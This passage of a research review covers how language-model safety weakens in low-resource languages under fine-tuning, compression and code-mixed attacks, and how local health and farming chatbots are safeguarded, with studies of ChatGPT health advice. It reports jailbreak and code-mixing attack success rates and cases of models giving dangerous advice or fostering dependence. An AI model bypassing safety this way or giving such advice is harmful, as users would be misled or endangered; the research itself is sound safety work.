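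Nikkumbh and colleagues advise deployers to repeat their safety tests in every language they serve. They also suggest running the guard on answers to harmless prompts to check whether it now raises more false alarms, and asking a native speaker to read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One of their fine-tunes took less than an hour and a half on a laptop, so a small team can easily change a model in less time than it takes to find someone to check it.

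Repeated fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety further. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after training on medicine, to 61.5 after law and to 24.9 after three more subjects. The model is old and the test did not compare languages, but the pattern is a concern for a charity that fine-tunes its model on new material every year.

Most of these experiments used instructions or short tasks. Teams working on a poorly supported language may first train a model on large amounts of ordinary text, such as news articles. The effect of that step on refusals is less clear. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the review of 50 studies, describes one experiment in which training on harmless data in new or even invented languages weakened safety.

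### Compression and smaller models

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Using four bits for each would reduce the total to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, although some parts usually stay at higher precision.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed several models and gave them harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ use 4 bits, and LLM.int8() uses 8. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

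| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), LLM.int8() | −0.2 | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), LLM.int8() | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The 4-bit methods did more harm in Korean and Arabic than in English, while 8-bit compression changed little. Some of the lost safe answers became irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which the researchers counted separately from harmful ones. Llama's result with GPTQ probably reflects general damage to the model, since its accuracy on an English multiple-choice safety test also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

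Converting a model to a 4-bit format can reduce its safety more in English than in some other languages. One such format raised Tiny Aya's flagged rate by 5.5 points in English and by about 2 points in Korean, Chinese and Swahili, while a second had no detectable effect. After fine-tuning, the first format added 4.8 points in Swahili and 1.1 in English, so a deployer should test the exact version it plans to use.

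Studies of text quality also disagree. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that in models with under 4 billion parameters, 3-bit compression damaged text prediction two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such difference in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Both may be right, because a large model can probably lose more precision before its quality drops. Compression methods often use sample text to determine where precision matters, and *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that multilingual samples can preserve quality better than English ones. None of these results shows how compression affects refusals.

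A deployer can avoid compression by using a smaller model, but that model may be less safe from the start. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered 83.2% of harmful English prompts before Hawkins and colleagues had changed it. In the TukaBench tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less safe in African languages than the larger Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer choosing between a compressed large model and an uncompressed small one would have to test both.

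### Why the same message costs more

A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers commonly build its vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens, but few Amharic sequences are frequent enough to join, so the tokenizer cuts Amharic words into small fragments.

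*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared the number of tokens per word across translations of the same sentences. GPT-5's tokenizer used 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.64 in Hausa, 2.26 in Yoruba and 8.97 in Amharic. The number also depends on the script. Bambara needed 2.41 tokens per word in Latin letters and 10.86 in the N'Ko alphabet.

Counting per word exaggerates some of these gaps, because one Amharic word can express what takes several in English. If an Amharic translation needed 75 words for every 100 in English, the per-word ratio of 7.4 would fall to 5.5 for the same message.

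More tokens also mean slower answers, since a model writes one token at a time. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.73 times as long to process Telugu, and 1.92 times as long to process Sinhala, with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 as with a tokenizer made for that language. Tokens also fill up the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Somide estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic, which leaves less room in Amharic for retrieved guidelines and earlier messages.

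Suppose an advice line handles 100,000 messages a month. For each message, the model reads 500 words of instructions, documents and conversation, then writes 100 words. As a second check, the same model reads another 500 words (the question, the answer and the service's rules) and replies with one word, which costs almost nothing. Somide's June 2026 prices per million tokens are $2.50 read and $10 written for GPT-5, and $0.39 read and $0.97 written for Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

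| Model and language | Answering, per month | Second check, per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | $275 | $153 |
| GPT-5, Amharic | $2,018 | $1,121 |
| Gemma 4, English | $36 | $24 |
| Gemma 4, Amharic | $89 | $59 |

With GPT-5, dropping the second check would save $153 a month in English and $1,121 in Amharic. The Amharic figures are probably too high, for the reason given above, but a charity with a fixed budget would still have a much stronger incentive to drop the check in Amharic. Its users would also get answers sooner, because the check has to finish before the answer goes out.

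The service could save money without dropping the check. If 350 of the 500 words in the check are rules and the service keeps them in English, the Amharic check costs $443 instead of $1,121. Switching to Gemma 4 would save more than dropping the check, because it costs less per token and uses only about three tokens per Amharic word. The service would have to test the new model's safety, though.

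Providers charge in dollars, so the bill can also rise when the local currency falls. Somide calculates that the naira's fall from about 900 to 1,360 to the dollar between January 2024 and June 2026 raised the same bill by 51% in naira.

### Three families of repair

The review of 50 studies sorts repairs into data adaptation, objective optimisation and mechanistic alignment.

Data adaptation means giving a model better training examples. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a cheap method of this kind:

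1. Before fine-tuning, they put a set of harmful prompts to the original model and kept 47 of its refusals in English, Korean and Chinese.
2. They added five copies of each refusal to the 1,800 harmless examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model as before.

The guard flagged 6.2% of the Korean answers in both runs used for this comparison, down from 15.5% and 18.9% without the added refusals. Before any fine-tuning, it had flagged 5.2%. The repair added a few minutes at most to training, but the model now refused about 15% of harmless English questions that sounded alarming, up from 9.6%. No person read the repaired model's answers, and the guard may have been biased towards the explicit refusals that the method teaches.

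Many of the data projects in the review, including CultureGuard, produced guard models, which don't change the chatbot's own refusals. One Hindi project trained a chat model instead. It translated examples with a large Llama model and filtered them for quality. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Objective optimisation changes what the training rewards. Ordinary preference training needs pairs of answers, which are hard to collect in a language with few annotators. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) tried an alternative in Singlish, Singapore's English-based everyday speech. The researchers first trained SEA-Lion, a Southeast Asian model, on examples of suitable answers. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely.

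Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the refusal rate on toxic prompts from 9.3% to 98.5% and cut toxic output from 50.5% to 9.8%. KTO then raised refusals to 99.6%. According to the review, the combined method cut toxicity by 99%, far more than the first stage alone. Singlish is close to English, which probably made the task easier than it would be in Twi.

Safety training has weaker results in more distant languages. In *LASA* (2026), training on example answers cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe response rate from 37% to 2% in Korean but only from 46% to 38% in Swahili. Preference training lowered the Swahili rate to 19%. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones.

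Mechanistic alignment works directly on the parts of a model that affect safety. Al Hakim and colleagues used this idea to repair the damage from compression. They measured how sensitive each parameter was to a set of harmful prompts and to a set of ordinary instructions, and subtracted one from the other:

safety score = sensitivity on harmful prompts − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

The researchers set β, the weight given to ordinary ability, to 1, so a parameter that scored 5 on harmful prompts and 2 on ordinary ones would have a safety score of 3. They then added a similar score for social bias. They kept the 60% of parameters with the highest totals at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits.

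With ordinary AWQ compression, Llama gave safe answers to 9.6% of the harmful Korean prompts and 24.7% of the Arabic ones. With the protection, it gave safe answers to 66.1% and 89.1%, far above even the uncompressed model's 15.2% and 31.9%. Protecting parameters should preserve safety, but it is not obvious why it would add so much, so another team should repeat the test. The method also saves only 30% of the memory instead of 75%, because it keeps 60% of the parameters at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4, an average of 11.2 bits each.

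Some attempts to make models safer have the opposite effect. The review describes one in which training multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out made the increase smaller.

### Repairs for teams with little computing power

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Somnath Banerjee and colleagues propose a programme for researchers in the Global South who cannot afford to retrain a whole model. The first step is to test models in local languages and in text that mixes languages. The team's own test set has 3,150 prompts in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

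Their main technical proposal is to adjust only the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in a given language. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Changing about 3% of the parameters improved safety in all ten languages while preserving general ability. Code-mixing raised the success rate of attacks from about 9% to 69%, and they propose a correction that directs the model's attention back to the dangerous words. It recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which would leave an attack success rate of about 21%.

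They would also have local people judge which answers are culturally harmful and train models on those judgements. Finally, they would check every correction in each language, because errors that researchers had corrected in English often remained in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

These proposals rest mainly on the group's own laboratory studies. They save computing power but still require access to the model's parameters and someone who can change them.

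Teams can also misjudge a repair if they rely on refusal rates, because a model that is weak in the language may only look safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found this in Hausa. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned small models on their African safety data, proper refusals replaced answers that had been harmless only because they were poor. Counting only harmful answers could miss this improvement. Adding explicit safety labels to the training data helped one model and hurt another.

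The review concludes that researchers have barely tested most of these methods in African languages. Laboratory tests usually examine one change at a time, whereas a clinic may fine-tune a model, compress it and then try to repair it. The review also describes an open-weight OpenAI model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people, an error that better refusals probably would not have prevented.

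## Interviews with the teams that build and run local systems

A team with real users has to combine several safeguards, pay for them and find people to run them, while a laboratory can test one at a time. In June and July 2025, Dennison and colleagues interviewed ten developers and seven subject experts from eight non-profit systems about how they did this. Together the systems cover 18 languages. ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI are pseudonyms.

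| System | What it does | Scale | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Answers pregnant women and new mothers by text message in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria | About 350,000 women | Nurses answer urgent questions |
| CataractBot | Answers eye-surgery patients in India | About 2,000 patients | Doctors check answers |
| ASHABot | Answers community health workers in India | About 5,000 workers | Supervisors answer what the bot cannot |
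| FarmerChat | Advises farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria | About 15,000 farmers | Experts choose the documents |
| VetBot | Advises Indian farmers about livestock | Under 500 users | Volunteers report problems |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans in India | About 1,100 teachers | Teachers correct the plans |
| ReadAI | Tests children's reading in Colombia and India | About 5,000 children | Assessors correct the scores |
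| LegalTranslateAI | Translates court judgments in Bangladesh and India | About 120,000 judgments | Translators edit and judges approve |

The sample leaves out failed systems, because a system needed active users to qualify. AI4D's *Getting to scale*, which describes a research project on PROMPTS, notes that many pilots look promising but far fewer reach lasting national use. Only seventeen people were interviewed, about two per system, and none of them as a patient, farmer or pupil.

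The researchers compared the interviews with published documents and sent each team a summary to correct. These checks catch factual errors, but the study has no figures on how often a system harmed anyone. Two of the four authors had helped build CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot. They took no part in the interviews, though their experience shaped the questions. The study is good evidence of what teams did and where they lacked resources, but weak evidence that their safeguards worked.

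### Documents, rules and reviewers

ASHABot, CataractBot and VetBot answer from documents that experts have approved. Teams can also choose documents to follow local policy. The government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh promotes farming without chemicals, so FarmerChat searches only the state government's documents there, not its own general library.

Approved documents can still be wrong. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which test users marked nine of 374 answers inaccurate. Three of these errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The search can also find the wrong passage. VetBot returned treatments for goats when users asked about lambs, because the Tamil word for goat, *aadu*, is also part of the term for lamb, *semmari aadu*.

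Several teams keep their documents in English even though users write in other languages. FarmerChat's library draws on thousands of videos made by farmers in local languages. Software translates the transcripts, but people still have to check the translations.

Some systems add a model that reviews answers before they go out. Shiksha Copilot, FarmerChat and PROMPTS give this model examples and instructions, and it rejects answers that break the guidelines. Dennison and colleagues don't report how many bad answers these models caught or missed. The tests of guard models suggest that the share they catch varies by language. One health developer told the interviewers that suicide prevention was especially hard in languages other than English, because people often describe suicidal feelings in metaphors.

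Most teams relied more on people than on these automatic checks. For Shiksha Copilot, teachers had to review about 4,800 lesson plans in every state, or about 800 for each of six grades. They must do so again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts said this work threatened the project's long-term survival. LegalTranslateAI's translators do most of the work themselves and use the software for first drafts. A judge must approve each final translation, which still carries a disclaimer that it has no legal standing.

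### A text message to PROMPTS

Jacaranda Health, the non-profit that runs PROMPTS, began sorting messages by urgency because it could not keep up with them. According to IDRC, a Canadian development funder that supported the work, the service was soon receiving over 1,000 messages a day, and it began using its first AI program in 2019. The service now receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. If nurses answered them in order of arrival, a woman who was bleeding might have to wait while they answered hundreds of questions about diet.

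A message now goes through these steps:

1. A mother sends a text message, which she can do from a basic phone without paying for mobile data.
2. A classifier works out what the message is about and gives it an emergency-risk score.
3. Urgent and medical questions go to a help desk staffed by people.
4. A language model writes answers to the other questions.
5. A second model checks each answer against the mother's question.
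6. Answers in Swahili go out directly. At the time of the interviews, a help-desk worker first reviewed those in Hausa.

Ready-made classifiers consistently failed because mothers mix local languages with English, so the team labelled about 100,000 real messages by hand for its own. Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) describes an earlier version, which sorted questions into 176 topics. The team started with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and adapted it to the way the mothers write by training it to predict hidden words in more than 900,000 unlabelled messages. The team then trained it on questions that clinically trained staff had labelled.

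The classifier sorted messages in two stages. The first model chose among 58 topics, five of which were broad groups such as pain. If it chose one of those groups, a second model picked the exact topic, such as back pain. The first model had a recall of 84%, and the second had 83% on general pregnancy questions. If their errors were independent, the two together would get about 70% of pregnancy questions exactly right. A message with the wrong topic might still get the right priority, but these scores don't show what share of emergencies the classifier missed.

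Few charities could label 100,000 messages. A cheaper option is to give a general model written instructions, as *Script Gap* (2025) did for maternal-health messages in Indian languages. Its prompt tells the model to label each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. When a message could be either an emergency or insufficient information, the model must label it an emergency. That rule should catch more vaguely worded emergencies, but it will also send nurses more non-urgent questions.

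Jacaranda also trained its own language model further, because existing models barely supported languages such as Hausa. The training data included BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. A developer said that waiting a year for better commercial models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. Commercial models later outperformed the in-house one in Swahili. The labelled messages should remain useful, because the team can test any new model on them.

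Even a small organisation could copy the PROMPTS team's rule of reviewing answers in a new language more strictly than those in an established one. The team planned to stop reviewing Hausa answers once feedback had given the developers enough confidence, but Dennison and colleagues report no numerical threshold. One possible threshold would be 300 consecutive answers without a harmful error, which a model that made such errors 1% of the time would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The rule now affects more people. eHealth Africa (2026) announced in March that PROMPTS had launched in Hausa and English in Kano, northern Nigeria, aiming to reach 25,000 mothers at first.

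Dennison and colleagues report that the AI handles about 80% of questions. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the share at about 70% and says that about a dozen nurses handle the rest, which would be at least 250 questions per nurse per day. Either way, most mothers get an answer that no person has read. More than 85% of the questions in Jacaranda's 2023 account were general ones about pregnancy. How the system separates general questions from medical ones therefore matters a great deal, because a mother may think a headache is an ordinary part of pregnancy when it is a danger sign.

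*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an earlier version of the service, before it had a language model. The trial followed 6,139 women from 40 health facilities, half of which offered PROMPTS. The service slightly improved women's knowledge, their preparation for birth and three kinds of care, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. It had no statistically significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, although the results are compatible with a small benefit. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect effects on their health. It also tested the whole service, so it can't isolate the effect of sorting urgent messages.

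### Doctors who checked and supervisors who could not

CataractBot and ASHABot are based on the same open-source software, and both depend on experts who have other jobs. CataractBot's experts checked most answers within hours, while ASHABot's experts seldom produced an answer.

Dennison and colleagues write that doctors reviewed every CataractBot message before patients received it. But according to *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024), patients got an answer in about nine seconds, marked as unverified, and an expert approved or corrected it later. The design may have changed before the 2025 interviews, or Dennison and colleagues' description may be inaccurate. The order matters because the experts' checks took 160 minutes on average, long enough for a patient to act on a wrong answer.

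The doctors judged 84.5% of the medical answers accurate and complete. Their corrections usually added information, and only about 8% of the medical corrections changed a fact. Some of those changes reflected personal preference. One doctor approved an answer that allowed patients to wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another wanted two weeks. Their reviews introduced this contradiction into the chatbot's documents, and it went on to give both periods.

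These results apply mainly to English, the language of about 87% of the messages. The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 18.6% of questions in Indian languages and 26.7% of voice messages, compared with about 13% of questions overall.

Ramjee and colleagues tested ASHABot with 20 community health workers and 15 of their supervisors in rural Rajasthan. The supervisors were nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, so the software forwarded each question it could not answer to several of them and waited until at least three agreed.

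| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the study | 24 weeks | About 15 weeks |
| What experts saw | Nearly every answer | Questions the bot could not answer |
| Share they dealt with | 92% of answers checked | 7% of forwarded questions answered |
| Average wait | 2 hours 40 minutes for a check | 59 hours for an agreed answer |

ASHABot failed to answer 264 questions and sent supervisors 6,915 requests for help with them, of which they accepted 1,491. To prevent mistakes, three supervisors had to agree on an answer before the health worker received it. Questions received 2.3 replies on average, so only 19 got an agreed answer, usually after the health worker had found one elsewhere. The rule also held back answers that may have been right.

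The supervisors didn't reply for several reasons. They were busy and got nothing in return, and some thought the questions too basic. Some feared leaving a record of what they didn't know. Others couldn't tell what the health worker meant, such as when the speech software turned BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC". They couldn't ask for details through the bot. One supervisor didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman could safely walk because the answer depended on the pregnancy.

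Even supervisors who replied promptly would have missed some errors, because ASHABot forwarded a question to them only when it had no answer. It answered 1,348 clinical questions itself. If 5% of those answers were wrong, the software would not have sent about 67 mistakes to a supervisor. The researchers and the charity's staff monitored conversations during the study, but that becomes harder with 5,000 users.

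The health workers were supposed to catch such mistakes, and a short training session had warned them that the bot could be wrong. Many tested it on questions they could already answer, were satisfied, and then checked it less often. They tended to believe it over their supervisors, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. They were reluctant to say "I don't know" to a supervisor, but they liked that the bot said it, and they trusted its other answers more as a result. Trusting a supervisor over the bot could also lead to mistakes. One health worker rejected the bot's correct advice on when to take iron tablets after her supervisor confirmed the mistaken advice she already knew.

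Dennison and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing and staff. Cataract patients expected their doctors to be busy, while a health worker often needed an answer during a home visit. CataractBot's doctors had also been answering patients in WhatsApp groups before the software arrived, whereas ASHABot gave the supervisors a new task. The researchers cite Toyama's amplification thesis, which fits the contrast well. But the two studies differed in setting, users and rules, so we can't tell from them how much each factor mattered.

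### Bias that nobody checked for

The teams worked on accuracy and on preventing obviously dangerous answers. Dennison and colleagues found that the teams gave no attention to cultural, caste and identity-based biases because they lacked time and resources. The interview guide included questions about which biases developers had found and how they tested their remedies, so the interviewers probably didn't miss such work by failing to ask about it.

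The teams adapted their systems to local life. Shiksha Copilot's developers noticed that the model used Caesar salad to teach rural Indian children about nutrition, so they instructed it to use Indian examples. Its experts also divided the state of Karnataka into three regions with different food, dialects and wildlife, and the software let teachers choose among examples from each. Even with local examples, a lesson can still present one caste's customs as the norm.

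Checking answers one at a time is also a poor way to find bias. Suppose a chatbot recommends a private specialist to patients with high-caste surnames and a crowded public clinic to others. A doctor might approve every answer because each is medically reasonable. To find the pattern, someone would have to send the same question under different names and compare the replies. This takes little computing power, so a small team could do it if somebody had the time.

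Measures taken to protect privacy may sometimes also reduce bias. CataractBot removes identifying details before sending a question to the model. If those details include surnames, the model loses a common clue to caste. It still receives the patient's age and gender, which could affect its answers.

### Delays, basic phones and missing speech recognition

Every extra check makes users wait longer for an answer. ASHABot translates a question, searches its documents and translates the answer back, so health workers had to wait at least 30 seconds before sending another message. FarmerChat's developers tried a cheaper way to run a model adapted to farming, but dropped it because it slowed conversations too much. PROMPTS avoids the translation and search steps because its model answers directly in the local language. But its answers are less predictable than those of a model that works from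 approved documents, which is one reason the team sends risky questions to people.

The device limits which safeguards are possible. PROMPTS uses text messages because many low-income mothers have only basic phones. VetBot's team wanted to use WhatsApp, but setting up a business account took so long that they built a web application instead. ReadAI runs on the assessors' own devices, so it works without a connection. ASHABot's users had smartphones but often deleted their chats to free up storage, which also removed advice they might have wanted to reread.

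Many users would rather speak than type, but speech software supports fewer languages than text models do. FarmerChat's model could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but no software could transcribe spoken Kikuyu. Where such software exists, transcription errors can change a question before it reaches any safeguard. FarmerChat's developers worried that the software might confuse "mushroom" with *masoor*, or red lentil, which could lead to correct advice about the wrong crop.

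They therefore test each new speech model on recordings from their own users, compare its output with correct transcripts, and penalise errors in the names of crops, pests and diseases, which make up about 20% of the farmers' vocabulary. A smaller team could copy ASHABot, which showed health workers the transcript whenever it couldn't answer a voice message. The workers could see which words the software had got wrong, but some then stopped asking important questions by voice.

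Dialects caused similar trouble. FarmerChat's team listed Bhojpuri words that farmers in Bihar use in place of Hindi ones, and the software converts them to Hindi before sending the question to the model. VetBot's developers tried adding Tamil dialect words to their prompt, but there were too many, so they asked farmers to use standard Tamil. This shifted work to the farmers, and those who know only their dialect may get worse advice or none.

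### Lawyers, teachers and journalists

The eight systems had developers who could add safeguards. Many of the professionals Popken and Raman interviewed used language models in their own work, where the main safeguard is often the user checking the answer.

Singapore's small claims tribunals, where people appear without lawyers, use a chatbot to explain how to file documents. It saves claimants legal fees, but they may not be able to recognise a wrong answer. Lawyers in Singapore and Qatar use models to translate interviews and other documents. They can check the translations only if they read both languages and have time. Both countries are rich, so these examples provide little evidence about lawyers or courts with small budgets.

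Journalists in South Africa use models for routine stories, such as match reports and articles based on press releases, and those in India use them for sport, weather and share prices. This leaves more time for reporting that needs judgement. But an editor who is short of time might be tempted to skip checking a weather report that farmers rely on.

A teacher in Mexico had students put maths and physics questions to ChatGPT and then assess whether its answers were right. A school can copy this exercise cheaply if it has a teacher who knows the answers. But some Mexican schools have one computer for the whole building, and some teachers said they had received no guidance on using the models.

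Popken and Raman mostly describe potential rather than actual harm, and they don't say how many interviewees reported each practice. They also spoke to companies that develop language models. None reported evaluating harms in many countries at once, and those that assessed human rights risks mostly did so after building a model into a product. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken, proposes testing the models themselves against specific rights. For the Singapore chatbot, such a test could measure how often a wrong answer would cause a claimant to miss a deadline or lose a valid claim.

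## Real conversations and trials in clinics

The teams that build local systems could describe their safeguards but had few figures on harm. More direct evidence comes from records of what ChatGPT told people who asked about their health, and from trials in African clinics where a language model checked health workers' decisions. Risky answers were common in the ChatGPT records. In the trials, the model improved what clinicians wrote down, but no trial has yet shown that patients recover better.

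### Health questions put to ChatGPT

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who shared their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers recruited and paid them through Clickworker, a site for small online jobs. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 users were about health.

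A model judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored ChatGPT's answers in two passes. In the first pass, the researchers gave it only the conversation. It rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how likely harm was, how severe the harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it, for example by sending the user to a doctor. It then gave each answer an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation took the score of its lowest-scoring answer, and the researchers classed a score of 3 or less as high-risk.

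About one in five health conversations was high-risk, although the median score was 6. The rate was 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about a condition or its care, compared with 8–12% for general health information. Age and gender made little difference, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. In every country, more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

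Because each conversation is rated by its worst answer, long conversations look riskier than short ones. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of a high-risk score, 3% of one-answer conversations would be rated high-risk, compared with 26% of ten-answer conversations (1 − 0.97^10). The share of high-risk answers is therefore probably well below one in five.

For the second pass, another model read each user's earlier conversations and listed lasting facts relevant to health, such as a chronic illness, debt or family conflict. The judge then scored the answers again, this time on whether they were safe for that user. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had such a profile, and these were riskier than average to begin with.

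| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, conversations with a profile, first pass | High-risk, same conversations, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Giving the judge the user's profile raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy strength exercises to a user in India, and the judge first scored the advice 6. The judge lowered the score to 1 after the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because heavy lifting could cause a hernia.

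Some of the rise may come from the judge's instructions. The second prompt told it to look for vulnerabilities and let it take off a point for users who had several. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, whose scales had not changed, also moved towards more risk. But the judge gave those ratings after reading the same profile, so they are not an independent check. A better test would give the judge another user's profile and check whether the rise shrinks. Random variation in the scores cannot explain much of the rise, because it would move conversations in both directions, and about 1,030 conversations became high-risk while only about 150 stopped being high-risk.

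ChatGPT may also not have had access to some of the facts in the profile, since users had typed them in other conversations. Advice to lift heavy weights after abdominal surgery is dangerous whether or not the model had access to the earlier conversation. But if it did not, the remedy would be for it to ask about past operations before answering.

### What the answers got wrong

One of the researchers read 100 health conversations from each country and sorted the faults in the 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. Some conversations had more than one fault.

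| Fault | Share of the 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or harmful advice | 48% | Advising against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease |
| No referral, or playing down the urgency | 44% | Listing only harmless causes of chest pain during exertion |
| Harmful treatment or remedy | 25% | Giving a pregnant user doses of medicines without telling her to consult anyone |
| Reinforcing harm or dependence | 25% | Offering itself as the main support for someone in severe, long-term distress |
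| Unsafe diagnosis | 25% | Suggesting diet and exercise for severe anaemia that needed urgent care |

Refusal training would have prevented few of these failures, because most of the users, like the health worker in Rajasthan, asked innocent questions.

The researcher found a concrete fault in all 128 conversations that the judge had flagged, which is some support for the judge. But nobody searched the other conversations for faults it had missed. The scoring rules, which come from earlier research with invented patients, also reward advice to see a doctor. In the first pass, an answer could earn that credit even if the user couldn't reach a doctor.

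### Newer models were not steadily safer

Most of the health conversations each used one version of ChatGPT's model throughout, so the researchers could compare versions. The table shows the high-risk share in the first pass for three of these versions.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
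| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The rate rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The paper describes a fall with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria, but in its figures the rate also fell in Brazil and Pakistan. The GPT-5.2 figures come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

The high-risk share rose from 19.0% to 27.8% among the 240 users who asked health questions of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a change in who used ChatGPT does not fully explain the rise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking for longer. Longer conversations would raise the share even if each answer were as safe as before.

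The mini models did worse than the full ones. GPT-5-mini's rate was 30–41%, compared with 19–24% for GPT-5, though different groups of people may have used each model.

GPT-3.5's low rates contrast with its results in an earlier test. In August 2023, Si, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, trained people to act as patients, each with one of nine common diseases, and instructed ChatGPT to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country. Each disease came up three times. ChatGPT recommended needless or harmful medicines in 23 of the 27 consultations, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct.

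Both results can be right. The actors always presented an illness to treat, while many real users only wanted general information, and the test counted needless medicines along with dangerous ones. Si and colleagues also cite studies in which primary care providers in countries such as China, India and Kenya gave needless or harmful medicines in 28–64% of visits and diagnosed correctly in 12–52%. ChatGPT diagnosed correctly in 74% of its consultations. A patient might therefore get a better diagnosis but a worse prescription from the chatbot than from these providers, but nobody compared the two in the same test.

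### Mostly English, with no rich country to compare

The conversations are weak evidence about low-resource languages. The safety paper gives no results by language, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same users as largely proficient in English. In India, about 69% of the conversations in the main health category were in English. English was also the main language in Nigeria and Pakistan, as Portuguese was in Brazil. These shares are approximate because the language-detection software performs poorly on text that mixes languages and on Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters.

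The researchers have released language labels for the conversations and safety labels for the health ones. If the two sets can be matched, someone could compare the risk in English with the risk in other languages among Indian users. Hindi speakers would need to check the language labels and the judge's scores.

The study also had no users in a rich country, so it estimates how risky ChatGPT's answers were for its users but not whether the risk has anything to do with where they live. If a fifth of ChatGPT's health answers are high-risk in London too, its safeguards work no worse for the study's users than for Londoners, however bad the answers are. The users were paid online workers, who differ from the patients of a rural clinic, and nobody found out whether they followed the advice or came to harm.

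### A second reader in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients. While an officer fills in the patient's electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert before continuing, but can disregard its advice.

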